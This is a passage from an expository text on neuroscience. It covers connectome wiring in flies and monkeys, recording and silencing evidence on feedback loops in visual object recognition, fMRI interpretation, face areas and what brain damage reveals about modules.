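The rows are only roughly comparable, since the fish and mouse samples cut off many of the neurons' branches. The fly's excess remained sevenfold when Lin and colleagues also matched the amount of wiring between brain regions, so connections between neighbouring cells don't fully explain it. An earlier map, *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2020), shows the same excess in every region and among all cell types. It includes a set of 25 cells with all 600 possible connections among them.

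Patterns of three neurons give more mixed evidence. A simple chain, in which A connects to B and B to C, is rarer than expected by chance, while two closed patterns are more common. In the feed-forward triangle, A connects to B and C, and B also connects to C. In the other pattern, the three neurons form a ring. The fly's brain contains about 4.0 million feed-forward triangles and 0.28 million rings, a ratio of 14 to 1. If the directions of the three connections were random, the ratio would be 3 to 1. The brain therefore has many loops, but its triangles are still mostly feed-forward.

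Lin and colleagues also identified a "rich club" of 40,218 neurons, about 30 per cent of the brain, each with more than 37 connections in total. Two members are 5.4 times as likely to connect as two neurons picked at random. Most of this difference arises because neurons with many connections will often connect to each other by chance, and the preference beyond chance is a few per cent at most. The club's size is more informative, because the equivalent group in the worm has only 11 neurons, some of them known to command movement. The fly's brain seems to have no such small set of hubs. When Lin and colleagues deleted the best-connected neurons first, the remaining network stayed connected until they had removed every neuron with more than about fifty connections. It then split into the left and right halves of the brain.

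The 78 anatomical regions of the fly's brain are only partly separate. About 52 per cent of the total connection strength lies within regions, and the other 48 per cent crosses between them. Simon's building, in which good walls separate the rooms, is a poor model for a brain divided this way, though it might fit some other division better.

### A map of the brain and nerve cord

A fly's nerve cord, the counterpart of our spinal cord, contains the neurons that drive its legs and wings. Earlier adult maps covered the brain of one fly and the cord of another. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates and colleagues, 2026) maps both in a single adult female, with 155,916 neurons in total. Software traced the cells through 7,010 slices, and 155 people spent a total of about 39 working years correcting its mistakes.

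Bates and colleagues wanted to estimate how much any neuron could affect any other. Their model resembles the two-part loop of the previous section, but every neuron is a part. They feed a steady signal s into one neuron and let the activities x settle to the values that satisfy

x = Wx + s

where W is the table of connection weights. Each weight is a share of the receiving cell's synapses. If 20 of a cell's 200 incoming synapses come from one neuron, that connection has a weight of 0.1. The "influence" of the first neuron on a target is the logarithm of the target's final activity, plus a constant that keeps the score from being negative. The equation is linear and therefore quick to solve, so Bates and colleagues could calculate about 24 billion scores, one for every pair. The method covers all routes at once, including loops, and doesn't require anyone to sort the neurons into stages first.

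They then looked at the neurons that act on the body by moving muscles, releasing hormones or controlling internal organs. In most cases the strongest influence on these neurons came from sensors in the same body part. For example, sensors in the pharynx, which the fly uses to swallow, have the strongest influence on the neurons that move it. More distant sensors, such as those in the crop, where the fly stores food, have weaker effects. The crop sensors might stop the fly eating when the crop is full.

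These loops close through the body. The sensors affect the muscles through neurons, and the muscles affect the sensors by moving the pharynx. Removing the nervous system from the fly would break the loop even if every synapse stayed intact, and what remained might look like a feed-forward path.

About 3,100 neurons run up or down the neck and link these local circuits. Bates and colleagues sorted them by their synaptic partners into 17 clusters and matched 13 of these to behaviours such as walking, grooming, feeding, steering in flight and escaping from threats. One pair of neurons shows how a loop might work within a cluster. When a surface looms in front of a flying fly, a neuron descending from the brain makes the fly extend its legs to land. An ascending neuron that receives signals from the legs inhibits this descending neuron, so touching the surface could stop the extension.

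In what Bates and colleagues call the classical view, signals pass from the senses to a central decision-maker in the brain, which sends commands to the muscles. The map fits this view poorly. More neurons descend from the brain (1,316) than act directly on the body (1,031), which would be odd if the descending neurons carried only a few simple commands. The clusters also influence each other directly. For example, the walking and escape clusters both strongly affect the posture cluster. Bates and colleagues compare this arrangement to subsumption architecture, a robot design in which separate controllers for different behaviours can recruit or suppress each other without a central planner.

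The mushroom body and the central complex, which handles navigation, have little influence on the neurons that act on the body. Bates and colleagues suggest that these regions supervise some behaviours but are unnecessary for many others. Experiments on headless flies support part of this idea. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* recounts that the nerve cord alone, with suitable stimulation, can produce patterned movements for walking, flight, grooming and courtship song.

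The map is therefore evidence for modules, but against a single pipeline from input to output. Bates and colleagues also divided most of the brain and cord into 13 networks, chosen to have many connections inside each network and few between them. Many of these structural modules span both brain and cord, and most of the behavioural clusters are split between two or three of them. A researcher who divided the fly by density of wiring would therefore get different parts from one who divided it by behaviour.

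Some of the labels are also uncertain, because only 9.3 per cent of the neurons in the neck had known functions, and Bates and colleagues inferred the functions of the rest from their connections. Some cells don't fit a single label. For example, one descending neuron is wired both to increase wing power and to release a hormone that mobilises the fly's energy stores.

A more basic limit is that researchers have identified the cells on both sides of only 18 per cent of the synapses. This matters less if the missing synapses are close to a random sample, because each weight is a share of a cell's input and would stay about the same. The connection strengths also agree well with those in earlier maps. The influence scores are a bigger worry because they don't distinguish excitation from inhibition or measure loop gain. The weights onto each cell can't add up to more than 1, so no loop in the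 model can amplify a signal, even if the real loop does. Bates and colleagues say the scores are "no substitute for experiments".

### The visual cortex of monkeys

Anatomists trace connections in the monkey brain by injecting tracers, substances that travel along axons and reveal which areas connect, because nobody has mapped the whole brain synapse by synapse. Felleman and Van Essen (1991), in *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*, gathered the results of many such experiments on macaques. They counted 25 areas of cortex that are mainly or entirely visual, plus seven others with strong visual input, and found reports of 305 pathways among these 32 areas, nearly a third of the number possible.

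Felleman and Van Essen classified each pathway as forward, feedback or lateral by the layers of the cortex in which it ends. Forward connections end mainly in the middle layer, feedback connections mostly avoid it, and lateral connections end in all layers. They then looked for an arrangement in which every area sits above those that send it forward connections. The arrangement they found had ten levels, starting with the primary visual cortex, or V1, which receives signals from the eyes through a relay in the thalamus.

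Most pathways in Felleman and Van Essen's diagram of visual areas run in both directions, although the diagram is often taken as support for explaining vision one stage at a time. Some pathways also fit the hierarchy badly, and the strongest apparent exception they found was a pair of areas whose connection looks like feedback in one direction and lateral in the other. The rules for ranking areas by the layers where their connections start and end don't determine a single order, since about 150,000 hierarchies fit the data equally well.

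Later counts of labelled cells made the order more precise. Forward connections come mostly from cells in the upper layers and feedback from cells in the lower ones, and the proportion from the upper layers changes steadily with the number of levels between two areas. The counts also show that most connections are short and that pathways weaken with distance. The hierarchy is therefore real, but the areas in it mostly send signals both ways.

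Majka, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of feedback varies greatly even within V1 (*Feedback to the primary visual cortex is highly concentrated on the central visual field representation*). They injected tracers at 12 sites in V1 across six marmosets. Axon endings take up the tracer, which travels back to the cell body and labels the neurons that connect directly to the injected site. To allow for differences between injections, the researchers divided the number of labelled cells in each cortical area by the number in the thalamic relay.

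For area V2, the largest source of feedback, this ratio fell roughly tenfold between places that handle vision 2 degrees from the centre of gaze and those that handle it 18 degrees away. The fitted curve implies a steeper fall of about 27 times, though the data are compatible with anything from 7 to 100 times. Four of the five most central injections were in the same animal, so the exact figure may well change.

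Majka and colleagues had predicted the pattern from a theory that peripheral vision mainly selects what to look at, while central vision recognises it with the help of feedback. If the theory is right, a feed-forward account of V1 could be fairly good for things in peripheral vision and much worse for whatever the animal is looking at. But cell counts don't show how much the feedback changes V1's activity, and recordings are needed to test its role in recognising objects.

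The tracers also labelled cells far outside the visual areas. Of roughly 98,000 labelled cells in other parts of the cortex, about half were in V2, and the rest were spread over more than 60 areas, with 218 in areas that handle hearing. This small pathway is one possible route for the illusion of the flash and the two beeps, and it makes strict encapsulation of vision less plausible.

### One wiring diagram, several behaviours

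Two loops can have identical synapse counts in a connectome and still behave very differently. In the two-part loop, A and B excited each other with a loop gain of 0.9, and an input of 1 made A respond at 10. If B instead inhibited A just as strongly, the gain would be −0.9 and A would respond at only 0.53. Removing B would then raise A's activity instead of reducing it.

Predicting which chemicals the synapses release helps with this problem. Lin and colleagues found that the most common two-way connection in the fly joins an excitatory neuron to an inhibitory one, which suggests that many of its shortest loops limit activity. But synapse strength also matters. If both connections in the exciting loop were half as effective as assumed, the gain would be 0.225 and A would respond at 1.29 instead of 10. The same map is therefore compatible with a loop that dominates the circuit or one that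 has little effect on it.

Rachel Wilson, one of the scientists behind the 2026 fly map, says in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* that it is something of a mystery how the fly's cognitive regions affect behaviour so much through such weak and scattered connections. These regions may affect fewer behaviours than biologists have assumed, or a few synapses in the right place may have large effects, as Watson and Pollack warned. The Transmitter also reports that researchers have found mismatches between wiring and measured signals in flies and worms.

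A connectome can't show by itself that a cluster is a functional module. Even a complete wiring diagram may not settle what a circuit does, as happened with a small circuit in the crab's stomach. If the fly's grooming cluster is a functional module, silencing it should stop the fly grooming but leave its walking, feeding and flight intact. The connectome can help identify which neurons to silence, but the prediction still has to be tested experimentally.

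## What recordings show in vision and across the brain

Visual areas of the brain send signals both forward and back, but the feedback might be too weak or too late to affect what an animal recognises. Recordings can help settle this because electrodes track the activity of neurons millisecond by millisecond. Most of the evidence comes from the ventral stream, the series of visual areas from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to complex shapes and whole objects, such as faces.

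### The case for a single forward sweep

Monkeys and people move their eyes several times a second, so each glance is short. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* uses the term "core object recognition" for judging in a single glance which objects are present. Primates do this accurately even when a picture appears for less than 100 milliseconds (ms).

To find out when IT activity is enough to identify an object, researchers train a decoder, a program that predicts what the animal saw from the recorded activity. A linear decoder takes a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, which is roughly what a single neuron at a later stage could do. If it identifies the object correctly, the difficult part of recognition is already done. According to *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, IT neurons encode an object within 150 ms of a picture's appearance, in a form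 that remains usable despite changes in the object's size and position. Signals take about 10 to 15 ms to pass from one stage to the next, which seems to leave little time for them to return to earlier stages.

James DiCarlo's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has built much of the feed-forward case. It found that a weighted sum of IT activity between 70 and 170 ms predicts people's average performance on 64 recognition tasks. Feed-forward artificial networks also predict the activity of individual IT neurons. Researchers show a monkey and a network the same pictures, find the weighted sum of the network's units that best matches a neuron's activity, and test the match on new pictures. Such networks account for about half of the variation in IT activity that isn't noise. This is an impressive result for the feed-forward view because the networks learned only to label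 photographs.

The argument from timing is weaker. Feedback can affect the area below within about 10 ms, according to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, so even the first 150 ms of processing could include some feedback loops. IT activity also keeps changing while a monkey looks at a still picture. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* therefore treats the feed-forward account as a powerful first approximation.

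### Pictures that take longer to recognise

DiCarlo's laboratory then looked for pictures on which the approximation fails. Two monkeys and 88 people viewed 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and cars, and after each picture chose which of two objects it had shown. The researchers gave the same task to AlexNet, a feed-forward network with eight layers. The monkeys and AlexNet did about equally well on 149 "control" pictures, but the monkeys did much better on 266 "challenge" pictures.

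The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in IT and trained a separate decoder on each 10 ms of activity. For each picture, they noted when the decoder first did as well as the monkeys. The median was 115 ms for control pictures and 145 ms for challenge pictures. Both kinds of picture triggered activity in IT at the same time, to within a fraction of a millisecond, so the extra 30 ms came after the first signals arrived. Most of the delay remained when the researchers matched the pictures for contrast and other simple properties.

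AlexNet's predictions also got worse with time, accounting for 44 per cent of the predictable variation in IT activity at around 100 ms but less than 20 per cent once IT was solving the challenge pictures. This would be expected if a feed-forward network captures the first sweep of activity but misses the effects of loops.

Thirty milliseconds is enough for at least two more processing stages, but the recordings couldn't show where the extra processing happened. It might have involved loops between IT and earlier areas, lateral connections within IT, or signals from elsewhere in the brain.

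*Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (2020) tests one of these possibilities. The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, exchanges signals with IT and V4. DiCarlo and his colleague Kohitij Kar silenced part of it with a drug and recorded from IT while monkeys identified objects. IT activity became less informative from about 150 ms after a picture appeared, and the monkeys made more mistakes on the pictures that IT normally takes longer to solve. Both the activity and the mistakes became more like those of feed-forward models.

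This silencing experiment is the strongest evidence that loops matter for recognition, because the experimenters disabled one part of the system and observed the effect. The silencing might have deprived IT of general stimulation, but that would poorly explain why the deficits were concentrated in late activity and in pictures that are recognized late.

Regions outside the ventral stream also affect it. Textbooks distinguish this stream, which recognises objects, from a dorsal stream that guides action. Van Dromme, Premereur and colleagues (2016), in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Drives Inferotemporal Activations During Three-Dimensional Object Vision*, silenced a small area of the dorsal stream in macaques and found that activity in IT fell. The monkeys also became worse at categorising shapes by depth. Studying the ventral stream alone would not have revealed the dorsal stream's influence.

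### Partly hidden objects

When leaves or a fence hide part of an object, the eye receives less information about it, and loops might help by filling in what is missing. In *Dynamic representation of partially occluded objects in primate prefrontal and visual cortex* (2017), Fyall, El-Shamayleh and colleagues trained monkeys to judge whether two shapes were the same when dots covered part of the second one. They recorded from the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and compared the results with earlier recordings from V4 in the same monkeys.

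Of 216 prefrontal neurons that responded to the second shape, 98 were sensitive to how much of it the dots covered, and 71 of these tended to respond more strongly to more heavily covered shapes. V4 neurons at first responded more weakly to more heavily covered shapes. But 30 of the 85 V4 neurons had a second burst of activity, which was strongest when the dots covered a moderate part of the shape. The first V4 peak came at a median of 84 ms, the prefrontal peak at 157 ms, and the second V4 peak at 214 ms.

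This order fits a signal that travels from V4 to the prefrontal cortex and back. Fyall and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a model with such a loop. But the recordings from the two areas came from different sessions, and a third area could have driven both later peaks. The drug experiment makes prefrontal feedback more plausible, although it measured the effect in IT, not V4.

Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, studied how people recognise partly hidden objects using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Fifteen people saw images of camels, deer, cars and motorcycles for 34 ms each. When the whole object was visible, a decoder could distinguish the objects from the MEG signals starting 79 ms after the image appeared, and it was most accurate at 139 ms. When black circles hid 60 per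 cent of the object, these times rose to 123 and 199 ms.

In half the trials, Rajaei and colleagues showed a mask, a rapid series of scrambled images, almost immediately after the picture. Many researchers believe that a mask disrupts loops but leaves the first forward sweep largely intact. The mask had no significant effect when the object was fully visible, but when 60 per cent of it was hidden, the decoder no longer did better than chance. DiCarlo's laboratory likewise found that masks impaired monkeys' performance more on challenge pictures than on control pictures, unless the picture was shown for about a quarter of a second before the mask.

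Masking is weaker evidence than silencing because it is uncertain what a mask disrupts. A mask that only weakened the forward signal might also impair recognition more when most of the object is hidden, because the viewer already has less information.

Rajaei and colleagues think the loops in their experiment were mostly local, within the higher visual areas, because feedback from the prefrontal cortex usually arrives after 200 ms in people. Fyall and colleagues instead propose feedback from the prefrontal cortex. Both may be right, because human and monkey brains differ in size and the experiments used different tasks. Neither experiment rules out the other kind of loop.

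Shortening the viewing time has a similar effect to hiding part of the object. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports that when people saw pictures more briefly, their first wave of brain activity peaked earlier, but information about the object's category peaked later. In a simple forward chain, an earlier first peak should not lead to a later category peak. Loops probably compensate for the shortened forward sweep.

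Feedback also occurs when people look at clear pictures of familiar things. In *Recurrent connectivity supports higher-level visual and semantic object representations in the brain*, von Seth, Nicholls and colleagues (2023) used MEG to record people as they named 302 common objects. They tested whether activity in one region helped explain later activity in another, and whether the link concerned an object's appearance or its meaning. Signals about meaning travelled back from the frontal lobe to the temporal lobe between 250 and 500 ms. By then a decoder can usually distinguish the objects, so a feed-forward account may be nearly enough to explain how people tell objects apart, but not how they recall facts about them, such as that tigers are dangerous.

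### Lateral connections in the first visual area

Neighbouring neurons affect each other from the start of cortical processing. A neuron in V1 responds to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the view. If stripes at the same angle fill the surrounding area, most of these neurons respond less, even though the outer stripes alone have no noticeable effect on them. This "surround suppression" makes an edge stand out when it differs from its background.

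*A neural circuit for spatial summation in visual cortex* (Adesnik et al., 2012) traced part of the effect in mice to a class of inhibitory cells. These cells receive lateral connections from a wide area of V1, so they become more active as the stripes spread, and they then inhibit the neurons in the middle. Reducing the activity of these cells weakened surround suppression. Feedback from later areas also contributes to the effect.

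A V1 neuron's activity is therefore hard to describe from its own small patch of the visual field. *Recurrent networks improve neural response prediction* (2021) tests how much this matters for natural images by fitting artificial networks to recordings from macaque V1 and V2. The recurrent networks predicted the neurons' average activity better than feed-forward networks of matching size and design. This advantage held across many network sizes and amounts of training data.

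### Two transfers within one sweep

Researchers often average IT activity over the first sweep, as if each area finished processing before passing a result to the next. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, using simultaneous recordings from V1, V4 and IT. Two macaques viewed 1,000 photographs, ten from each of 100 categories. The researchers had implanted 16 grids of 64 electrodes in one monkey and 15 in the other, and mainly analysed the local field potential, a voltage that reflects the combined activity of many nearby cells.

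To find out when V4 sends new information to IT, Anthes and colleagues compared two predictions of IT activity at time t:

Ŷₜ = W·Yₜ₋d

Ŷₜ = Wᵣ·Yₜ₋d + Wᵢ·Xₜ₋d

Here Y is activity in IT, X is activity in V4, d is a delay, and each W is a table of weights fitted to the data. The first equation predicts IT activity from its own past, and the second adds the past of V4. If the second predicts more accurately, V4's past contains information about IT's future that IT's past does not.

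Anthes and colleagues found two periods in which V4 activity helped to predict later IT activity, whereas a single handover should produce only one. V4 activity at 46 ms helped to predict IT activity at 74 ms, and V4 activity at about 80 ms helped to predict IT activity at about 120 ms. The two transfers used different weights and carried different information. The early one grouped the photographs by simple visual features, much as the first layers of an artificial network do. The later one was more like the last layers, which group them by category.

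The researchers then tried to decode the category from IT. Guessing at random would be right 1 per cent of the time.

| Activity given to the decoder | Type of decoder | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best single 10 ms | Linear | 23.5% |
| Average over 70–170 ms | Linear | 24.6% |
| Average over 70–170 ms | Recurrent network | 25.4% |
| Twenty steps over 50–240 ms, shuffled during training | Recurrent network | 30% |
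| Twenty steps over 50–240 ms, in order | Recurrent network | 42.5% |

When the same kind of recurrent network received one unchanging pattern of averaged activity, it did hardly better than the linear decoder, so the recurrent decoder's greater power alone doesn't explain its success. The decoder in the shuffled control trained on all twenty steps, but in a random order each time, so it had as much data but couldn't learn how activity usually develops. Its score of 30 per cent suggests that most of the improvement came from the order of events rather than the amount of data.

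The pattern held in both monkeys and in a measure closer to the firing of individual cells. Averaging over the first sweep therefore discards much of the information IT activity carries about an object. It is less clear that loops produce the extra information, because a feed-forward system with a fast and a slow route could also deliver two waves of signals, and the order of changes in its activity would also be informative.

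The monkeys viewed passively and were rewarded with juice for keeping their eyes on a fixed point, so nobody knows whether they would have used this information to recognise anything. The evidence is also correlational. V4 activity predicts later IT activity, but Anthes and colleagues did not silence V4 at 80 ms to see whether the second wave would disappear. They name causal tests as a next step.

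### Whether a deeper feed-forward network would do as well

Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, tested for loops more directly. They recorded the first 300 ms of activity in several areas of the human ventral stream and trained artificial networks to reproduce how it changed. Recurrent networks did clearly better than feed-forward networks with the same number of adjustable weights. They also switched off lateral or feedback connections in the trained networks and concluded that both kinds of connection were important.

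A recurrent network reuses its weights at every time step, so it passes the signal through more nonlinear steps than a feed-forward network with the same number of weights. Its advantage might come from these extra steps rather than from the loops themselves.

The results on hidden objects illustrate the problem. Rajaei and colleagues built their recurrent model by rewriting a 152-layer feed-forward network as five stages with loops. It needed 13 rounds of its loops to match people on objects that were 60 per cent hidden, and 43 rounds when the objects were 80 per cent hidden. AlexNet did much worse, but it has only eight layers. Rajaei and colleagues say that the number of nonlinear steps is probably what matters for performance.

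DiCarlo's laboratory found the same with its challenge pictures. Feed-forward networks with more than twenty layers and a recurrent network with only four areas both predicted late IT activity better than feed-forward networks with eight layers. IT took even longer to solve the pictures that the deeper networks still got wrong.

A deep feed-forward network can therefore mimic some effects of loops, as we would expect from unrolling. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte still predict that models of vision will end up recurrent, because loops allow more processing on limited hardware. The choice between the two kinds of model may hardly matter to someone who only wants to predict how IT responds to new pictures.

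The choice between a feed-forward and a recurrent model matters more for predicting the effects of damage. A feed-forward network with 152 layers has no part that corresponds to the prefrontal cortex, so it cannot predict the result of the drug experiment. A recurrent model with a prefrontal stage could predict which pictures would suffer and when IT activity would begin to change. The feed-forward account of recognition is a good approximation for many pictures and for the first 100 ms or so, but it is wrong about which parts of the brain the animal needs.

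### Neurons that respond to combinations

Even a complete account of the loops would not explain what each neuron does. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex have mixed selectivity, meaning that each responds to more than one variable. M1 in the six-unit animal adds light and odour, so rotating the axes can recover both signals, but other neurons respond to a combination in a way that no sum can describe.

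Suppose the animal should swim when it detects light alone or odour alone, but keep still when it detects both or neither. Let each signal be 0 or 1, and let a speed unit make the animal swim whenever a weighted sum of the signals exceeds a threshold. The threshold can't be below zero, or the animal would swim when it detected nothing. Each weight must exceed the threshold, so that either signal alone is enough. But then the sum of the weights also exceeds the threshold, so the animal wrongly swims when it detects both. Giving the speed unit M1 and M2 as inputs instead doesn't help, because they are weighted sums themselves.

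One more unit solves the problem if it is active only when light and odour occur together. The speed unit can then compute

light + odour − 2 × both

which is 1 for either signal alone and 0 otherwise. The extra unit has nonlinear mixed selectivity. It gives the activity a third dimension, and with three dimensions a single unit can learn any rule that sorts the four situations into "swim" and "keep still".

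Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, found the same principle in monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two pictures in order and then faced one of two kinds of memory test, which made 24 situations. The joint activity of 237 recorded prefrontal neurons had close to the maximum number of dimensions. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the number of dimensions fell, although a decoder could still tell which pictures they had seen. The nonlinear combinations therefore seem to help the monkeys choose correctly, though this evidence is correlational too.

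These neurons make it hard to give each neuron a named job. They also limit how well activity can be divided into subspaces, because the signal for "both" belongs to neither light nor odour. A researcher can still treat that signal as a part with its own job, but the part will make sense only as a step towards a particular decision.

### Recordings from the whole mouse brain

Most electrode studies record only from the few areas that researchers already suspect are responsible for the behaviour being studied. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that run the same experiment, instead recorded from almost the whole brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) reports on 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas across 139 mice.

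Each mouse saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a reward. The patch was sometimes faint or missing. For a while it appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time, then it switched to favour the other, so a mouse could do better by tracking the likelier side.

Information about the patch appeared first in the familiar visual areas and then in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, where activity built up towards a choice. This sequence fits a feed-forward path fairly well. But activity linked to the coming movement and responses to the reward appeared almost everywhere in the brain.

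In a companion paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), Findling and colleagues could decode the mouse's expectation about which side the patch was more likely to appear on in 20 to 30 per cent of areas, including V1 and the thalamic relay that supplies it. This is hard to explain in purely feed-forward terms, because the expectation depends on earlier trials and is present before the patch appears.

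The map is strong evidence against the idea that choosing or moving happens in one place, but weaker evidence that every area contributes. When a mouse turns a wheel, it also shifts its body, moves its whiskers and sees the patch slide across the screen, and all of these affect neurons. The brain may also send copies of a motor command to areas that have no part in producing it. A decoder can detect the movement from these copies as readily as from the activity that causes it.

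### The dispute over human brain imaging

Researchers studying people mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Its smallest unit, a voxel, usually contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. A typical study compares two tasks and marks the voxels where the signal differs too much to attribute to chance. The resulting images show a few bright patches, and readers easily assume that these are where the brain carries out whatever the task required.

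The patches of activity that brain scans show depend partly on how much data researchers collect. In *Whole-brain, time-locked activation with simple tasks revealed using massive averaging and model-free analysis*, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues (2012) scanned three people 100 times each while they did a simple visual task. After averaging the scans, they found that activity in more than 95 per cent of the brain followed the timing of the task. In *The tip of the iceberg*, Noble and colleagues (2024) argue on similar grounds that ordinary studies detect only the largest effects and so make functions look more localised than they are.

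The objection is fair in that an unmarked voxel has not been shown to be inactive. But activity that follows the timing of a task may have little to do with performing it, since a person also becomes more alert and prepares to respond. A tiny response in 95 per cent of the brain is compatible with a few areas doing nearly all the processing the task requires.

Another objection concerns what an active area reveals. Russell Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, asked how confidently someone could infer that a task involves language if Broca's area is active. In a database of published experiments, the area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language and 199 of 2,353 that did not. These rates are 19 and 8.5 per cent. For somebody who starts with even odds, seeing the activity raises the probability of language to

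0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085) ≈ 0.69

That is a modest gain for the most famous language area in the brain.

Averaging across people may explain part of this weak result. Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011), in *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, first located each person's language areas by comparing brain responses to sentences and to strings of made-up words. They then gave the same people arithmetic, memory, attention and music tasks, and the language areas responded little or not at all to most of them. A later study by Fedorenko and colleagues found that within Broca's area, a patch specialised for language lies next to one that becomes active in many kinds of difficult task. The exact positions differ from person to person, so averaging blends the two into one area that seems general-purpose.

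"Broca's area" was thus a poor unit to divide the brain into, and drawing better boundaries revealed a more specific function. The language areas are still spread over several parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. Their specialisation supports the idea of functional modules, but not that each function has a single location.

### Face areas and the problem of naming a job

Face recognition is the best case for a specialised brain region. In people, the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain, responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. Macaques have several similar patches. In *A cortical region consisting entirely of face-selective cells*, Tsao and colleagues (2006) recorded from one of these patches and found that 97 per cent of the neurons that responded to pictures preferred faces.

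Haxby and colleagues (2001) gave a reason to doubt modular decomposition in *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex*. They could tell from fMRI which of eight kinds of picture a person was viewing, even when they left out the areas that responded most to that kind. Information about faces is therefore present outside the face areas, and the face areas also contain information about other objects. But decoding can't show which of this information the brain uses.

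*A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* addresses that question by silencing a face patch. Two macaques searched cluttered scenes on a touchscreen for human faces, monkey bodies or shoes. The experimenters then injected a drug into the patch and checked its spread with a scanner. The monkeys became worse at finding faces but not at finding bodies or shoes, and silencing areas outside the patch did not impair their search for faces. This is good evidence for a functional module, but only half of a double dissociation.

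Some researchers accept that brain regions have stable functions but think everyday names describe those functions badly. Price and Friston (2005), in *Functional ontologies for cognition*, discussed a region of the left fusiform gyrus, near the face areas, that others had called the visual word form area. It responds when people read, but also when they name pictures and when blind people read Braille. Price and Friston suggested that its function is to link sensory signals to appropriate responses.

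That description fits all the findings, but it would also fit much of the rest of the brain. A broad label is rarely contradicted because it makes few predictions about new experiments. The narrower name is wrong about some tasks, but it at least predicts that damage to the region will impair reading.

Bao and colleagues (2020) give a more precise description in *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*. They took the activity of a feed-forward network's units in response to many pictures and found the two directions in which it varied most. One roughly separates living from non-living things and the other separates compact shapes from spiky ones, so together they divide objects into four groups. In macaques, the face patches respond best to compact, animal-like things, the body patches to spiky, animal-like things, and a third set of patches to spiky, inanimate-looking objects.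 No known region responded best to the fourth group, compact and inanimate-looking objects, so Bao and colleagues searched inferotemporal cortex for patches that did, and found them.

Accurate predictions can justify a description like "compact and animal-like", even though no one would have thought of that as a job for a brain area. The description also means we can't tell from silencing the face patch whether the monkeys lost the ability to find faces or to find compact, animal-like things in general. Bodies are spiky and shoes don't look alive, so neither is both compact and animal-like. Round objects that resemble animals but have no face would make a better test.

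## What damage and silencing show about parts

Recordings can show that a part of the brain carries a signal, while damaging or silencing the part can show that an ability depends on it. Neurologists have reasoned from injuries to functions since Broca's time, and silencing a monkey's face patch with a drug is a modern version of this method. Even when an ability depends on a part, it is hard to establish that providing the ability is the part's job.

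### From damage to function

A person with a damaged knee may walk normally but be unable to run. This is a single dissociation, in which one ability suffers and another doesn't. It doesn't show that the knee is for running and not for walking. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) explains that running may just demand more of the knee.

A double dissociation rules out the explanation that one task is just harder than the other. Schneider (1969) found that hamsters without a visual cortex couldn't learn to tell patterns apart but could still locate objects by sight. Hamsters without superior colliculi, a pair of midbrain structures that help turn the eyes and head towards things, had the opposite problem. If telling patterns apart were just the harder task, the second group should have failed at it too.

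Two patients with opposite weaknesses do not always show that two tasks depend on separate parts. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, explains that the tasks may instead draw on one resource in different ways. If one task suffers more from light damage and the other more from heavy damage, two patients can have opposite weaknesses because they have lost different amounts of that resource. But the patient with less of it left should then do worse on both tasks. The patient CAV read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, while PW read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones. Each did better than the other on one kind of word, so a difference in the amount of damage can't explain their opposite weaknesses.

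The usual conclusion is that the brain has separate modules for the two tasks. That conclusion also requires assuming that the undamaged parts keep working as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls this the "locality" assumption and argues that it is probably false in general.

### When the undamaged parts change

Farah describes patients who lose much of their knowledge of living things but keep most of their knowledge of tools and furniture. If damage has only local effects, the brain seems to need a separate store for knowledge of living things. Farah instead divides knowledge into what things look like and what they do or are for, with each kind supporting the other. People know living things mainly by their appearance, so damage to visual knowledge affects living things most. Other facts about living things also become harder to retrieve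 because they have lost the support of visual knowledge.

Farah's alternative also assumes that the brain spreads each piece of knowledge over many units. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) argues in reply that one can reject the locality assumption without accepting that knowledge is distributed in this way. This seems right, since even the two-part loop violates the locality assumption when its gain is high, although its parts are plainly separate.

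Even very small circuits can mislead an experimenter. Parker (2022), in *Neurobiological reduction*, gives several examples with four neurons. In one, neuron X inhibits both Y and Z, and Z inhibits Y. Silencing X removes its inhibition of Y, but it also makes Z more active, so Z inhibits Y more strongly. If the two effects cancel, someone who records only from Y will conclude that X has no influence on it.

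In another of Parker's circuits, X inhibits Y, and Y excites the neuron that drives X. In the simulation, stimulating X makes Y oscillate, where an experimenter would expect Y only to become quieter. As Y's activity falls, X receives less drive and inhibits Y less, so Y recovers and the cycle starts again. The disturbance also spreads to a fourth neuron that X doesn't connect to and that has no role in the behaviour. Neurologists call such distant effects of local damage diaschisis.

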